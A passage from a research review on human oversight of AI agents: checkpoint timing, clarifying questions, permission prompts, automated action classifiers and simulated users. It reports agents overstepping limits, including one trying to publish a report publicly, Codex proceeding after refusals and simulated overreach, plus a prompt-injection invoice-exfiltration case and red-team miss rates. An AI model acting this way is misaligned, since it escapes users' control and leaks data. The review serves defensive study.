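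The two later studies avoided most of these complications by using questions with fixed answers from AssistantBench, a standard set of web tasks. But a fixed answer can depend on assumptions that the person asking would not make. In a question about shipping prices, the AssistantBench answer assumes that the parcel is not going to a private home, because a home address would require ticking a box. Three participants in the controlled study disagreed with the agent's assumptions and said they would have changed them for their own use.

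Magentic-UI also tended to do whatever was easiest on each website. It consistently treated the family as Washington residents for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. It treated them as non-residents for the aquarium, where the user has to tick a box to claim residency. A Washington family would be right to reject the aquarium answer, even if the agent had copied every price correctly.

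## When should an agent stop and ask?

Most people would rather check an agent's work partway through than only at the end, and they finish sooner that way if the agent goes wrong early. We don't yet know whether they also catch more mistakes, because the studies of timing measured speed, response rates and opinions instead.

### How far an early mistake spreads

Every check takes time and attention, but if a check comes late, an early mistake can spoil the steps that build on it. If an agent has a 5% chance of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% in a ten-step run and 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% in a five-step run.

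If the agent goes wrong at step 2 of a ten-step task and the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With a check after step 5, it has to redo four. If it goes wrong at step 8, it has to redo three steps either way.

To average over all the cases, count step *k* as spoiled if any of the first *k* steps went wrong. The expected number of spoiled steps in a ten-step run is then

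(1 − 0.95) + (1 − 0.95²) + … + (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 2.4.

The same sum for five steps is 0.7, so a run with checks halfway and at the end loses about 1.4 steps. The halfway check saves one step on average. If time is all that matters, it is worth making when it takes less time than one step of the agent's work. With a 1% chance of error per step, it saves only a quarter of a step. (These figures leave out any new errors the agent makes while redoing the work.)

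### A formula for when to check

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) expresses this trade-off as a formula. The researchers first watched eight people supervise real agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

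People usually looked at the final screenshot first. If it seemed wrong, they went back to the start of the record and read forward to the first wrong step. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work. Zhou and colleagues call these stages confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo, and their formula adds up the time for each.

Let *i* be the last step that the person has confirmed and *j* the step after which the agent will next stop. The expected time to finish the task is

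T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × B(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + B(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The example in the table uses the researchers' figures for an image-editing task, in which the agent gets 91% of steps right. The agent stops for the first time after step 4, and the error is at step 2.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Time to confirm whether the work up to step *j* is right | 10 seconds |
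| P(no error) | Chance that every step since the last check is right | 0.91⁴ ≈ 69% |
| B(j) | Shortest expected time for the rest of the task, from step *j* | from step 4 |
| P(first error at m) | Chance that *m* is the first wrong step | 0.91 × 0.09 ≈ 8% |
| D | Time to inspect the steps one by one up to the wrong one | 2 × 3 = 6 seconds |
| F | Time to tell the agent how to fix it | left out of the calculation |
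| R | Time for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j* | 3 × 10 = 30 seconds |
| B(m − 1) | Shortest expected time from the last correct step | from step 1 |

The researchers leave out F when they calculate the schedule because someone has to fix each error no matter where the checks are. They start from the final check, which always takes place, and work backwards, choosing the best next stop for each step.

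For a 16-step editing task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% or fewer of the steps right. If it gets 99% right, a single check at the end is best. If a few steps in the middle are harder than the rest, the checks cluster there. Checks should be further apart if each one takes longer, and closer together if redoing steps takes longer.

In the formula, people always recognise an error when they check, but in 5 of the 40 trials with real agents they failed to identify one. The formula also accounts only for time, so an email sent to the wrong person counts the same as a badly cropped photo if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents, however reliable, should always stop before high-stakes actions.

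### Testing the schedule on 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then recruited 48 people from a university community for sessions of about 15 minutes. They supervised a simulated agent that worked at a fixed speed and made errors copied from real agents, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item. The agent filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12, and cooked in the video game Overcooked in 16.

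Each participant did each task twice with slightly different content, once with checks at the times the formula recommended and once with a single check at the end. Both versions had an error at the same point. A seventh trial had no error, so they would not expect one every time.

| Task | Check at the end | Checks along the way | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 273 seconds | 225 seconds | 17% |
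| Image editing | 233 seconds | 216 seconds | 7% |
| Overcooked | 314 seconds | 265 seconds | 16% |
| All tasks | 265 seconds | 229 seconds | 14% |

As in the ten-step example, the benefit depended on where the error was. Checks along the way reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The extra checks saved people little of their own effort. Participants spent 78% of the time waiting for the agent, 13% confirming and 9% diagnosing. The checks cut diagnosis time by 17%, or about four seconds, but increased the time spent confirming. Nearly all of the 36 seconds saved must therefore have been time the agent would have spent redoing work. That saving matters less to someone who does something else while the agent runs.

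The comparison also flatters the extra checks, because all six of the trials compared had an error. At the accuracy rates used in the formula, about a third of runs would have none, and in those the extra checks only add time. If they add 15 seconds to a faultless run, the average saving falls to

⅔ × 36 − ⅓ × 15 = 19 seconds.

With an agent that goes wrong in one run in five, the same checks would add about 5 seconds on average, and the formula would give fewer checks.

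Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checks along the way, 7 preferred one check at the end, and 2 had no preference. 77% disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their flow, but they had no other work for the checks to interrupt. The only alternative was a check at the end, so we can't tell whether they would have liked a simple halfway check just as much.

In a separate simulation, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of checks and placed them at random. The formula's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random schedule. When all steps are equally reliable, the number of checks apparently matters more than their exact position.

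Participants wanted more checks on tasks that seemed important or difficult. Many considered shopping trivial and expected to check it less, although the agent made the most errors per step on shopping tasks. People can therefore misjudge when an agent needs checking.

### What people want to be asked about

Half of the Magentic-UI participants saw no need to approve adding items to a cart, but four wanted to approve payments. One of those four also wanted to approve sending emails, and another wanted to approve subscribing to a service. Mozannar and colleagues found that participants disagreed about the number of approval requests. Two thought it was about right, and two wanted more requests than strictly necessary so that they wouldn't miss an important decision.

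Three participants found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had just requested. The approval request gave them no new information. Some also wanted to be able to give answers other than yes and no.

Participants were more welcoming of questions that clarified what they wanted. Five asked for more of these when a task was underspecified. One, who wanted restaurant recommendations, would have liked the agent to ask about their budget and whether they were vegan. Two preferred to get several questions at once rather than spread out over time.

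Magentic-UI has a stricter rule for questions during execution. The agent may ask for help or clarification only after its other components have failed to complete the task. Mozannar and colleagues based this rule on informal testing, and they note that no clear signal shows when an interruption is appropriate. The rule keeps interruptions rare, but an agent that can finish the task by guessing won't ask, so it could recommend a steakhouse to the vegan.

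Tang and colleagues heard a similar complaint from people overseeing Operator. Operator asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but chose among several acceptable products without asking. One participant said it should pause "where I need to choose my objects". An agent that stops only before risky actions will not ask about harmless choices, such as whether to buy a blue shirt or a green one.

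### Fewer questions or better ones

Every extra question costs the user something. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured this cost in customer-service and shopping tasks. They give each question a cost of

1 + reading effort + avoidability,

where reading effort and avoidability each range from 0 to 1. Avoidability is high if the agent could have found the answer itself or doesn't need it. Asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable, for instance, while only the customer can agree to a particular replacement.

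A language model scores both qualities. To check the measure, the researchers showed people pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and asked which took more effort. Excluding ties, people agreed with the measure 75% of the time. Conversations with the same number of interruptions can evidently differ in effort.

Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limiting them to between one and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of their task score. Averaged over the limits, the score fell from 49.4 to 44.7 out of 100. Whether fewer questions justify a lower score depends on the task. A shopper might accept a slightly worse match to avoid two questions, but a traveler probably wouldn't accept a flight on the wrong day.

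Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers before sending it. This cut the demand on users' attention by another 13% and lowered the task score only slightly. The users in these tests were language models, which had no other work to interrupt and always answered, so the results are better evidence of which questions an agent can do without than of how people would respond.

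*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a theoretical model that takes the user's other work into account. The model counts the interruption from a notification separately from the time a person takes to answer. If the agent finds the answer itself and withdraws the question, the notification has still interrupted the user. Delay matters more for urgent tasks, so an agent may have good reason to interrupt about a purchase that is holding up other people and to save a minor question for later.

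### Leaving the agent to run

Eight of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running and review its work later, largely because it was slow. One said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

When they came back, four participants found it easy to see what the agent had done, helped by its summaries, and two found it difficult. One of the two said that if they missed the moment, "it's hard for me to go back". Two participants suggested a short summary of the current state of each task. Four wanted to correct a step that the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there, which would make coming back late less of a problem.

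In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company about waits of 15 seconds to several minutes. Ten said they often watched the agent for errors. One had stopped it after noticing it was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the traces hard to follow, and one regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

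Eleven of the 12 participants also switched to other work during waits, and seven used their phones or social media. They often stayed away longer than they intended. They couldn't plan around the wait because, as one put it, the agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a side chat that lists decisions the agent has made without asking, such as design choices the user never specified. The agent keeps working, and the user can look at the list or ignore it. Sixteen people built a web app and generated a video, with and without Sidecar. With Sidecar, they spent less time away from the task and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but their mental workload went up. Suggestions that looked many steps ahead were particularly tiring. The study compared Sidecar with no support, so the benefit could have come from the list of decisions or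 from having something relevant to do.

When someone has gone back to other work, an interruption can take up far more of their time than the seconds needed to answer. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes during architecture or security work. In Zhou and colleagues' image-editing task, the agent could redo all 12 steps in two minutes. In a task that short, a check that led to a ten-minute recovery would take more time than it could save, so it would be worthwhile only if the action was risky.

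### Between tasks or in the middle of one

If interruptions are less disruptive at some moments than at others, an agent could save its less urgent questions for those moments. Two studies of coding assistants tested when developers respond. In both, the assistant mostly offered help instead of asking for approval, so developers could ignore it without delaying any work.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied professional developers who used an assistant in their own work for five days. The assistant offered suggestions 229 times, at three kinds of moments. Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers made after a commit (saving a finished change to the project's history), 46% of the 35 made after an unclear request to the AI, and 31% of the 39 made after they had refused an edit by the AI. They dismissed 62% of the offers that followed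 a refused edit, and one developer compared these offers to advertising.

The pattern supports waiting for a natural break, but the offers differed in content as well as timing. The assistant offered to review the code after a commit, whereas after a refused edit it offered more help with something the developer had just turned down. Developers might have been equally unreceptive to that second offer an hour later. A fairer test of timing would make the same offer at randomly chosen moments.

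Kuo and colleagues also report that response rates stayed stable over the five days, but the number of computers with active users fell from 18 to 8 in that time. If the developers who lost interest stopped using the assistant, the rate among those who remained could have stayed stable even as interest fell across the whole group.

In an earlier laboratory study, *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers used three versions of an assistant. One mostly waited for requests. The other two also intervened unprompted, and one of these showed where it was working in the code. Programmers responded usefully to 53% of 398 unprompted interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They responded to 67% of interventions made when they ran the program, but ignored about half of those made when they completed a block of code. After a completed block, the assistant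 did little more than acknowledge the work and offer help.

Pauses in typing were a poor cue for when to interrupt. Participants said they were often thinking hard about a problem when they stopped typing, so an agent that waits for a pause may interrupt at the worst time. The researchers had expected idle programmers to have attention to spare.

The researchers also report that the largest number of disruptions came while people were writing code. But people also interacted with the assistant most at that stage. The published percentages allow a fairer comparison:

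| Stage | Interactions (approx.) | Disruptions | Disruptions per 100 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 384 | 18 | 5 |
| Debugging | 265 | 4 | 2 |
| Restructuring code | 55 | 1 | 2 |
| Other, such as design or tidying up | 300 | 32 | 11 |

Interruptions during debugging were rarely disruptive, perhaps because programmers had just run their program and wanted to know what was wrong. Interruptions while they were writing code were disruptive about as often as average, and interruptions in the other stages were disruptive most often, although the counts include interactions that the programmers started themselves.

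Participants spent about 19 seconds interpreting each response from the assistants that offered help unprompted, compared with 35 seconds for the one that waited to be asked, but they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. On a seven-point scale for disruption, they rated the assistant that waited 1.6, the unprompted one that showed where it was working 3.8, and the other unprompted one 4.6. The difference between the last two ratings could be due to chance.

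Response rates can also rise when an assistant makes fewer suggestions. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites a two-month study in which delaying code suggestions raised acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6%. If the delays cut every 1,000 suggestions to 250, developers would accept about 47 instead of 49. They would benefit from having far fewer suggestions to dismiss, but they wouldn't get a greater number of useful ones.

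These studies are a better guide to optional questions than to permission prompts. An agent can save a suggestion about code style for the next commit, but it needs permission before it deletes a database. To get that permission, it would have to wait, work on something else or interrupt the user.

### Does a welcome interruption catch more errors?

A developer who opens a suggestion has shown interest but may still accept bad advice or overlook a fault. Neither coding study planted errors and counted how many of them people caught at each moment. Zhou and colleagues did plant errors, but they report completion times and preferences, not how often people missed an error. Hossain and colleagues measured how often people approved harmful actions, but they varied what the approval prompt showed, not when it appeared.

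In He and colleagues' currency task, far more people distrusted the completed work than had distrusted the plan. This is the closest evidence on timing and catching errors, and it suggests that an agent should stop once there is something concrete to check, which isn't always when the user is free.

The benefit of a check also depends on how many errors the person catches. The halfway check in the ten-step example saves one step only if the person notices every error. At the 54% catch rate from the controlled study of finished answers, it saves about half a step. More checks may not make up the difference if people become less likely to refuse after many prompts, as Anthropic's testers seemed to.

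However, shorter stretches of work might be easier to judge. Zhou and colleagues' participants spent 38% less time per check when they checked along the way, because they had only the latest steps to consider. Having fewer steps to consider may also have helped them miss fewer errors, or they may just have looked less carefully.

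## Which changes to permission requests help people decide?

People seem to refuse more harmful actions when a permission prompt shows them what led up to the action. In one experiment, people who set rules in advance stopped fewer unwanted actions than people who answered every prompt, though such rules could let them decide once instead of dozens of times.

Designers can change who answers a request, what the request shows, or which answers it allows. Some of these changes have much more evidence than others.

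| Change | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| The user sets rules in advance | Experiment with 113 people |
| The prompt describes the consequence of the whole workflow | Experiment with 80 people |
| The prompt states whether the action can be undone | Wishes from surveys and interviews |
| The user can change the action instead of refusing it | Wishes from users, and one part of He and colleagues' experiment |
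| A model answers most of the prompts | Anthropic's tester study, and 44 of the 113 people above |

### Setting rules in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through one simulated day. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. These tasks required 11 of its 18 actions, such as booking an airport ride for $35. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages, were overreach because they went beyond the tasks.

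One group chose whether to allow or deny each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, so eight required actions ran automatically and people decided only on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.

The third group began by setting four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

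| | Approved every action | Model sorted first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

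The assistant completed most of the required actions in every group, so no group achieved its result by refusing everything. It completed 94% when people approved each action and 97% when the model sorted them. Completion also stayed high with user-written rules, although "never" rules blocked 11 of 385 required actions.

### Did fewer prompts let more through?

The group with its own rules saw fewer prompts and allowed more overreach, but the missing prompts account for little of the difference. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically. People approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. Even if they had seen and refused all 15, they would have blocked 112 of 245 actions (46%), a smaller share than either of the other groups blocked.

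People set their rules without knowing what the assistant would request. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four of their rules. That is understandable for spending, where "never" would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. But 23 people also chose to be asked about private information, and both of the actions that touched it were overreach. If everyone had chosen "never" for private information, the group would have blocked 133 actions (54%) without losing any required ones.

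It is less clear why people who set their own rules said yes so often. One reason is that people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, so the people who answered them were more willing to say yes. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even counting the actions that never reached a prompt, 60% of the overreach in this group went ahead, compared with 40% when people were asked to approve every action. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

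Overreach is also not always harmful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, people approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about under their own rules, 32% when every action needed their approval and 40% when the model sorted the actions first. Before the simulated day, all participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions, and some approvals went against those answers. In the own-rules group, 56 prompts for overreach went to people who had answered "never" to a similar action, and they approved 24 of them.

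Those earlier questions may have made everyone more alert to overreach than usual, and nobody had their own money or messages at stake. Yan also added people to the own-rules group later, without random assignment. Among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, the gap between user-written rules and approving everything was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had set rules.

The experiment found no reliable saving in total time from rules, but they could save more time over a longer period. People with rules spent about 31 seconds setting them and about 98 seconds answering prompts. On a second day like the first, they wouldn't need to set the rules again, so they would save about 44 seconds compared with people who approved everything.

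Yan suggests that an assistant could learn narrower rules from a person's answers. For example, after the person has approved several messages to the same friend, it could offer to stop asking about that friend. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) goes further and aims to automate the decisions, based on a study of how people decide in imagined situations. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people also approve requests when they are tired or rushed. A system that learned from such approvals would base lasting rules on decisions people made without paying attention.

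### When a permitted step completes a forbidden workflow

Some requests look harmless even to someone who reads them carefully. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices against the accounts and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

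The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is ordinary. A prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse. To see the problem, the user has to connect the attachment to the earlier copying step and the original instruction.

The Cumulative Consent Ledger, a redesigned permission prompt, shows the user how the agent's earlier steps bear on the action it wants to take. A monitor outside the agent records which files the agent reads and writes. For example, when the agent creates report.csv from invoice rows, the monitor adds those rows to the file's history. When the agent asks to send the file, the prompt shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a statement of the combined effect: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The user can open the recorded steps behind that statement.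 The prompt does not label the action a violation, so the user still has to judge it.

The monitor would need more than a file's history, because a correct table of totals also comes from the raw rows. It has to distinguish adding up the rows from copying them.

Hossain and colleagues tested the interface with 80 volunteers, each of whom judged 12 requests with one of four prompts. The third and fourth prompts contained the same facts, arranged differently.

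| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and log in time order | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from rearranging that information into a consequence statement could be due to chance. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the statement than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also decided about five seconds faster with the statement. It didn't help in the cases that were hardest to piece together, where the violation depended on several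 linked steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each prompt.

The extra information has drawbacks when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and people behave as they did in the study. With the short description, they would catch between four and five of the harmful requests, refuse about 80 harmless ones and spend about four and a half hours deciding. With the consequence statement, they would catch seven or eight, refuse about 140 harmless ones and spend about nine hours. Few people would keep reviewing requests this way, so detailed prompts are better suited to a small number of consequential actions than to every shell command.

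Hossain and colleagues assumed in the human study that the consequence statements were correct. They tested the monitor separately, without people, on two agents built on small open models. It detected 107 of 120 violations. When the software blocked whatever the monitor flagged or could not resolve, 13 of 240 attacks caused unauthorised effects, down from 110. The agents completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks with this blocking, down from 214.

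Nobody has yet shown people wrong statements from the monitor in this interface. Such statements might reassure them, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspected incorrect ticks did in their specification display. The researchers propose a follow-up study with deliberately wrong statements.

### Effects, undo and a third answer

Users often ask for better ways to see and limit what an agent does. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of practitioners wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, 56.1% wanted finer controls over permissions or resources, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. A record would help people find damage rather than prevent it, because they can check it only after the agent has acted.

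Practitioners were also wary of actions that are hard to undo. In the same survey, 69.2% were less likely to grant permission to delete files. One interviewee asks the agent, "why do you want to delete this?", prefers to delete the file personally, and relies on backups and version control in case of a mistake. Salerno and colleagues recommend that the prompt state whether the user can reverse an action, and how. Users could then tell whether the agent would be deleting a backed-up file or the only copy.

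*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers wanted agents that have clear limits, show what they are doing or can reverse their actions. Developers may want these things partly because they don't examine requests closely. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make developers review actions closely.

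Agents would also have less need to ask first if users could undo their actions. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions to let the user cancel. In *Morae* (2025), blind and low-vision users tried an agent that operates software for them. They asked for explicit confirmation at the end of a task, because some tasks had seemed complete when the agent had failed. The researchers suggest messages such as "Page numbers added—accept or undo?". An undo option works for page numbers, but not for reading a private message or sending an email.

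Some participants in the Magentic-UI study also wanted to answer with more than yes or no. A third choice would let users correct a request that is mostly right, for example by changing the recipient of an email. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the software toolkit LangChain already lets developers build prompts with the choices approve, edit and reject, and the coding agent Devin lets users attach comments when they approve a plan.

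He and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing a third choice, because people who were asked to approve each step could also specify a different action. Step approval significantly improved the results in only one of six tasks, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the third choice from the effect of being asked at all. An edit option helps people who have already noticed a problem, but it won't necessarily help them notice one.

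Refusals can be ambiguous too. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking for permission but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file might mean "don't open this file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". Salerno and colleagues want permission prompts to distinguish between the two.

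### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode removes most permission prompts instead of improving them. Before Claude takes an action, the software applies the user's permission rules, except for allow-rules so broad that they would let almost anything through. A classifier then checks whether the action is irreversible, destructive, aimed outside the user's environment or inconsistent with what the user wanted. If it finds no problem, the action runs without a prompt.

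If the classifier blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user could then decide what to do next. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

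The company has also given the classifier more information. Before Claude uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private, because the same command can be routine in one case and a leak in the other. Before Claude runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier receives information about which changes could be lost. Many permission prompts leave out such effects, and Zhong and colleagues argue that this pushes people towards always allowing. Some of the information that makes the classifier effective might therefore also help human reviewers.

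Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Users who had already set a different default kept it, while Enterprise customers and API users had to opt in at first. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. Some employers have set it as the default for their staff, including the healthcare company Garner Health, which did so for all 550 employees. Wide use of a default doesn't show that users prefer it, and Anthropic doesn't say how many switched back.

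### The case for an automated reviewer

In the tester study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers refused, and fatigue doesn't affect it over a long session. Auto mode adds a check for the many users who had already switched off permission checks. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypassing all checks. The classifier has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, although Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were justified.

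Outside firms have tested the system for Anthropic. One of them, the British AI safety organisation Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret, so Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in outside content could take over the agent. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, the attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 of 2,160 attempts, so the test provides very little evidence about what auto mode adds.

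The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about automated review in general. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when Codex had full access and 6% when its automated reviewer was on. A reviewer can apparently prevent many attacks when the underlying model is easier to mislead.

Anthropic also reports that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Those teams chose to adopt it, so they may already have differed from other teams, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work.

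### Less control over the rules

Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and a model that reviews actions with little transparency or user control. The Claude chatbot sometimes skipped the prompt even under "Needs approval", and its only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not ensure that they were asked every time. In Codex, users could turn off the automated reviewer, but only for all tools at once.

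The objection is weaker for Claude Code, where users can leave auto mode at any time and add actions that the classifier must never allow. Still, a language model interprets everything the user's rules don't cover, and it may do so inconsistently. Yan also built a classifier, based on a Claude model, to sort agents' tools by their consequences. It gave ten clear tools the same labels in all ten runs, but its labels for the type of action changed between runs for five of ten difficult tools. Anthropic's classifier is a different system and may be more consistent.

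Michael and Roesner prefer fixed rules that software enforces the same way every time. Such rules are predictable, but somebody has to write them, and the people in Yan's experiment mostly chose to put off the decision. Developers might write more decisive rules for their own projects than the public did for an imaginary assistant, although many of the rules Claude Code users have written allow nearly everything.

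Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A developer who reviews a few important changes may do much better than a tester who has clicked through fifty routine prompts. However, participants in Yan's experiment were not noticeably more careful when they got fewer, more relevant prompts. The group with the model knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. Seven of their ten prompts were for actions that went beyond the request, and they approved nearly half of those.

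In that experiment, the model passed every overreach action to a person, who made the final decision. Auto mode blocks the action first, so a hurried user can't approve it out of habit. But if the classifier has misunderstood the action, the user can approve it only if Claude asks. Hossain and colleagues suggest a compromise in which software blocks clear violations and people decide only the uncertain cases, with a prompt that states exactly what evidence is missing.

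## How do real approvers differ from simulated ones?

No study seems to measure whether a language model playing an ordinary user approves the same plans and actions as real users do. Researchers still often test agents with these simulated users because they cost little and can repeat a test thousands of times. Studies that compare simulated and real users in other ways find differences in how they write, how they rate the agent and how often the agent succeeds at its tasks.

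### Magentic-UI with a simulated user

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a standard test for AI assistants in which every question has one fixed answer. One question asks for the check digit that a fungal group's database ID would have if it were an ISBN. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, worked first alone and then with each of two simulated users.

One simulated user ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that outperforms GPT-4o on many tasks. The other ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written solution plan for each question, to mimic a person who knows the subject. Both commented on the agent's plan before it started, helped when the agent asked, and supplied a final answer if the agent had none.

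| | Agent alone | User with stronger model | User with solution plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30.3% | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Tasks where the agent asked for help | – | 4.3% | 10% |
| Requests for help in those tasks | – | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The requests for help explain only part of the gain. With the solution plan, the agent got about 35 more questions right than alone, but it asked for help on only about 16. The rest of the gain must have come from comments on the plan, answers the simulated user supplied, or chance.

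This simulated user supplied the final answer in about 29 tasks (18%). The solution plans often contained the correct answer, so Mozannar and colleagues tuned the instructions to stop the simulated user from revealing it. It still revealed the answer in about eight (6%) of the tasks where the agent gave its own answer.

In total, the answer may have come from the simulated user in 37 tasks, slightly more than the whole gain of 35. The researchers don't report how many of those answers were right, or how many of the questions the agent could have answered alone. The gain may therefore be due more to the simulated user having the solution than to its review of the agent's work. The simulated user with the stronger model did not have the solution, but it could also answer questions for the agent.

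Neither test says much about approving risky actions. GAIA asks for facts, so the simulated users had no payments or deletions to refuse.

### Is this a lower bound on what people add?

Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time and offer any kind of input. Their 12 real participants stepped in without being asked. For instance, they corrected the agent when it chose Monday prices after being told to use a weekend day, and when it searched for hotels in a blog post instead of on a travel site. People score 92% on GAIA questions without an agent, so a person who took over completely could add far more than either simulated user did.

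But the results are a lower bound only if real users never do worse than the simulated ones. Real users often miss errors, and some of He and colleagues' participants damaged plans that were sound. Suppose the agent alone is right in a share *a* of tasks, the user rescues a share *r* of its failures, and the user spoils a share *s* of its successes. Then

accuracy with the user = a + (1 − a) × r − a × s.

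In the test where the simulated user had the solution plan, the agent's accuracy without help was 30.3%. If that user turned no successes into failures, it corrected 31% of the agent's failures. In He and colleagues' alarm task, where editing did the most harm, people turned about 21% of successes into failures. A user who did that but also corrected 31% of failures would still raise this agent's accuracy to about 46%.

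The same user would lower the score of a better agent, such as the best one on GAIA's leaderboard as of July 2025, from 80% to about 69%. At these rates, the user does more harm than good once the agent is right more than 60% of the time. If people spoil only 3% of successes, that threshold rises to 91%.

The simulated users also read every plan and always answered immediately. Most people who ask an agent a question don't have the solution, and many have gone back to other work. The 51.9% is better understood as an estimate of what an attentive, well-informed helper could add to a weak agent.

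### Real and simulated users in Collaborative Gym

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent with both simulated and real users. The user and the agent shared a workspace, and either could act at any time. Together they planned trips, wrote the related-work sections of research papers, and analysed tables of data.

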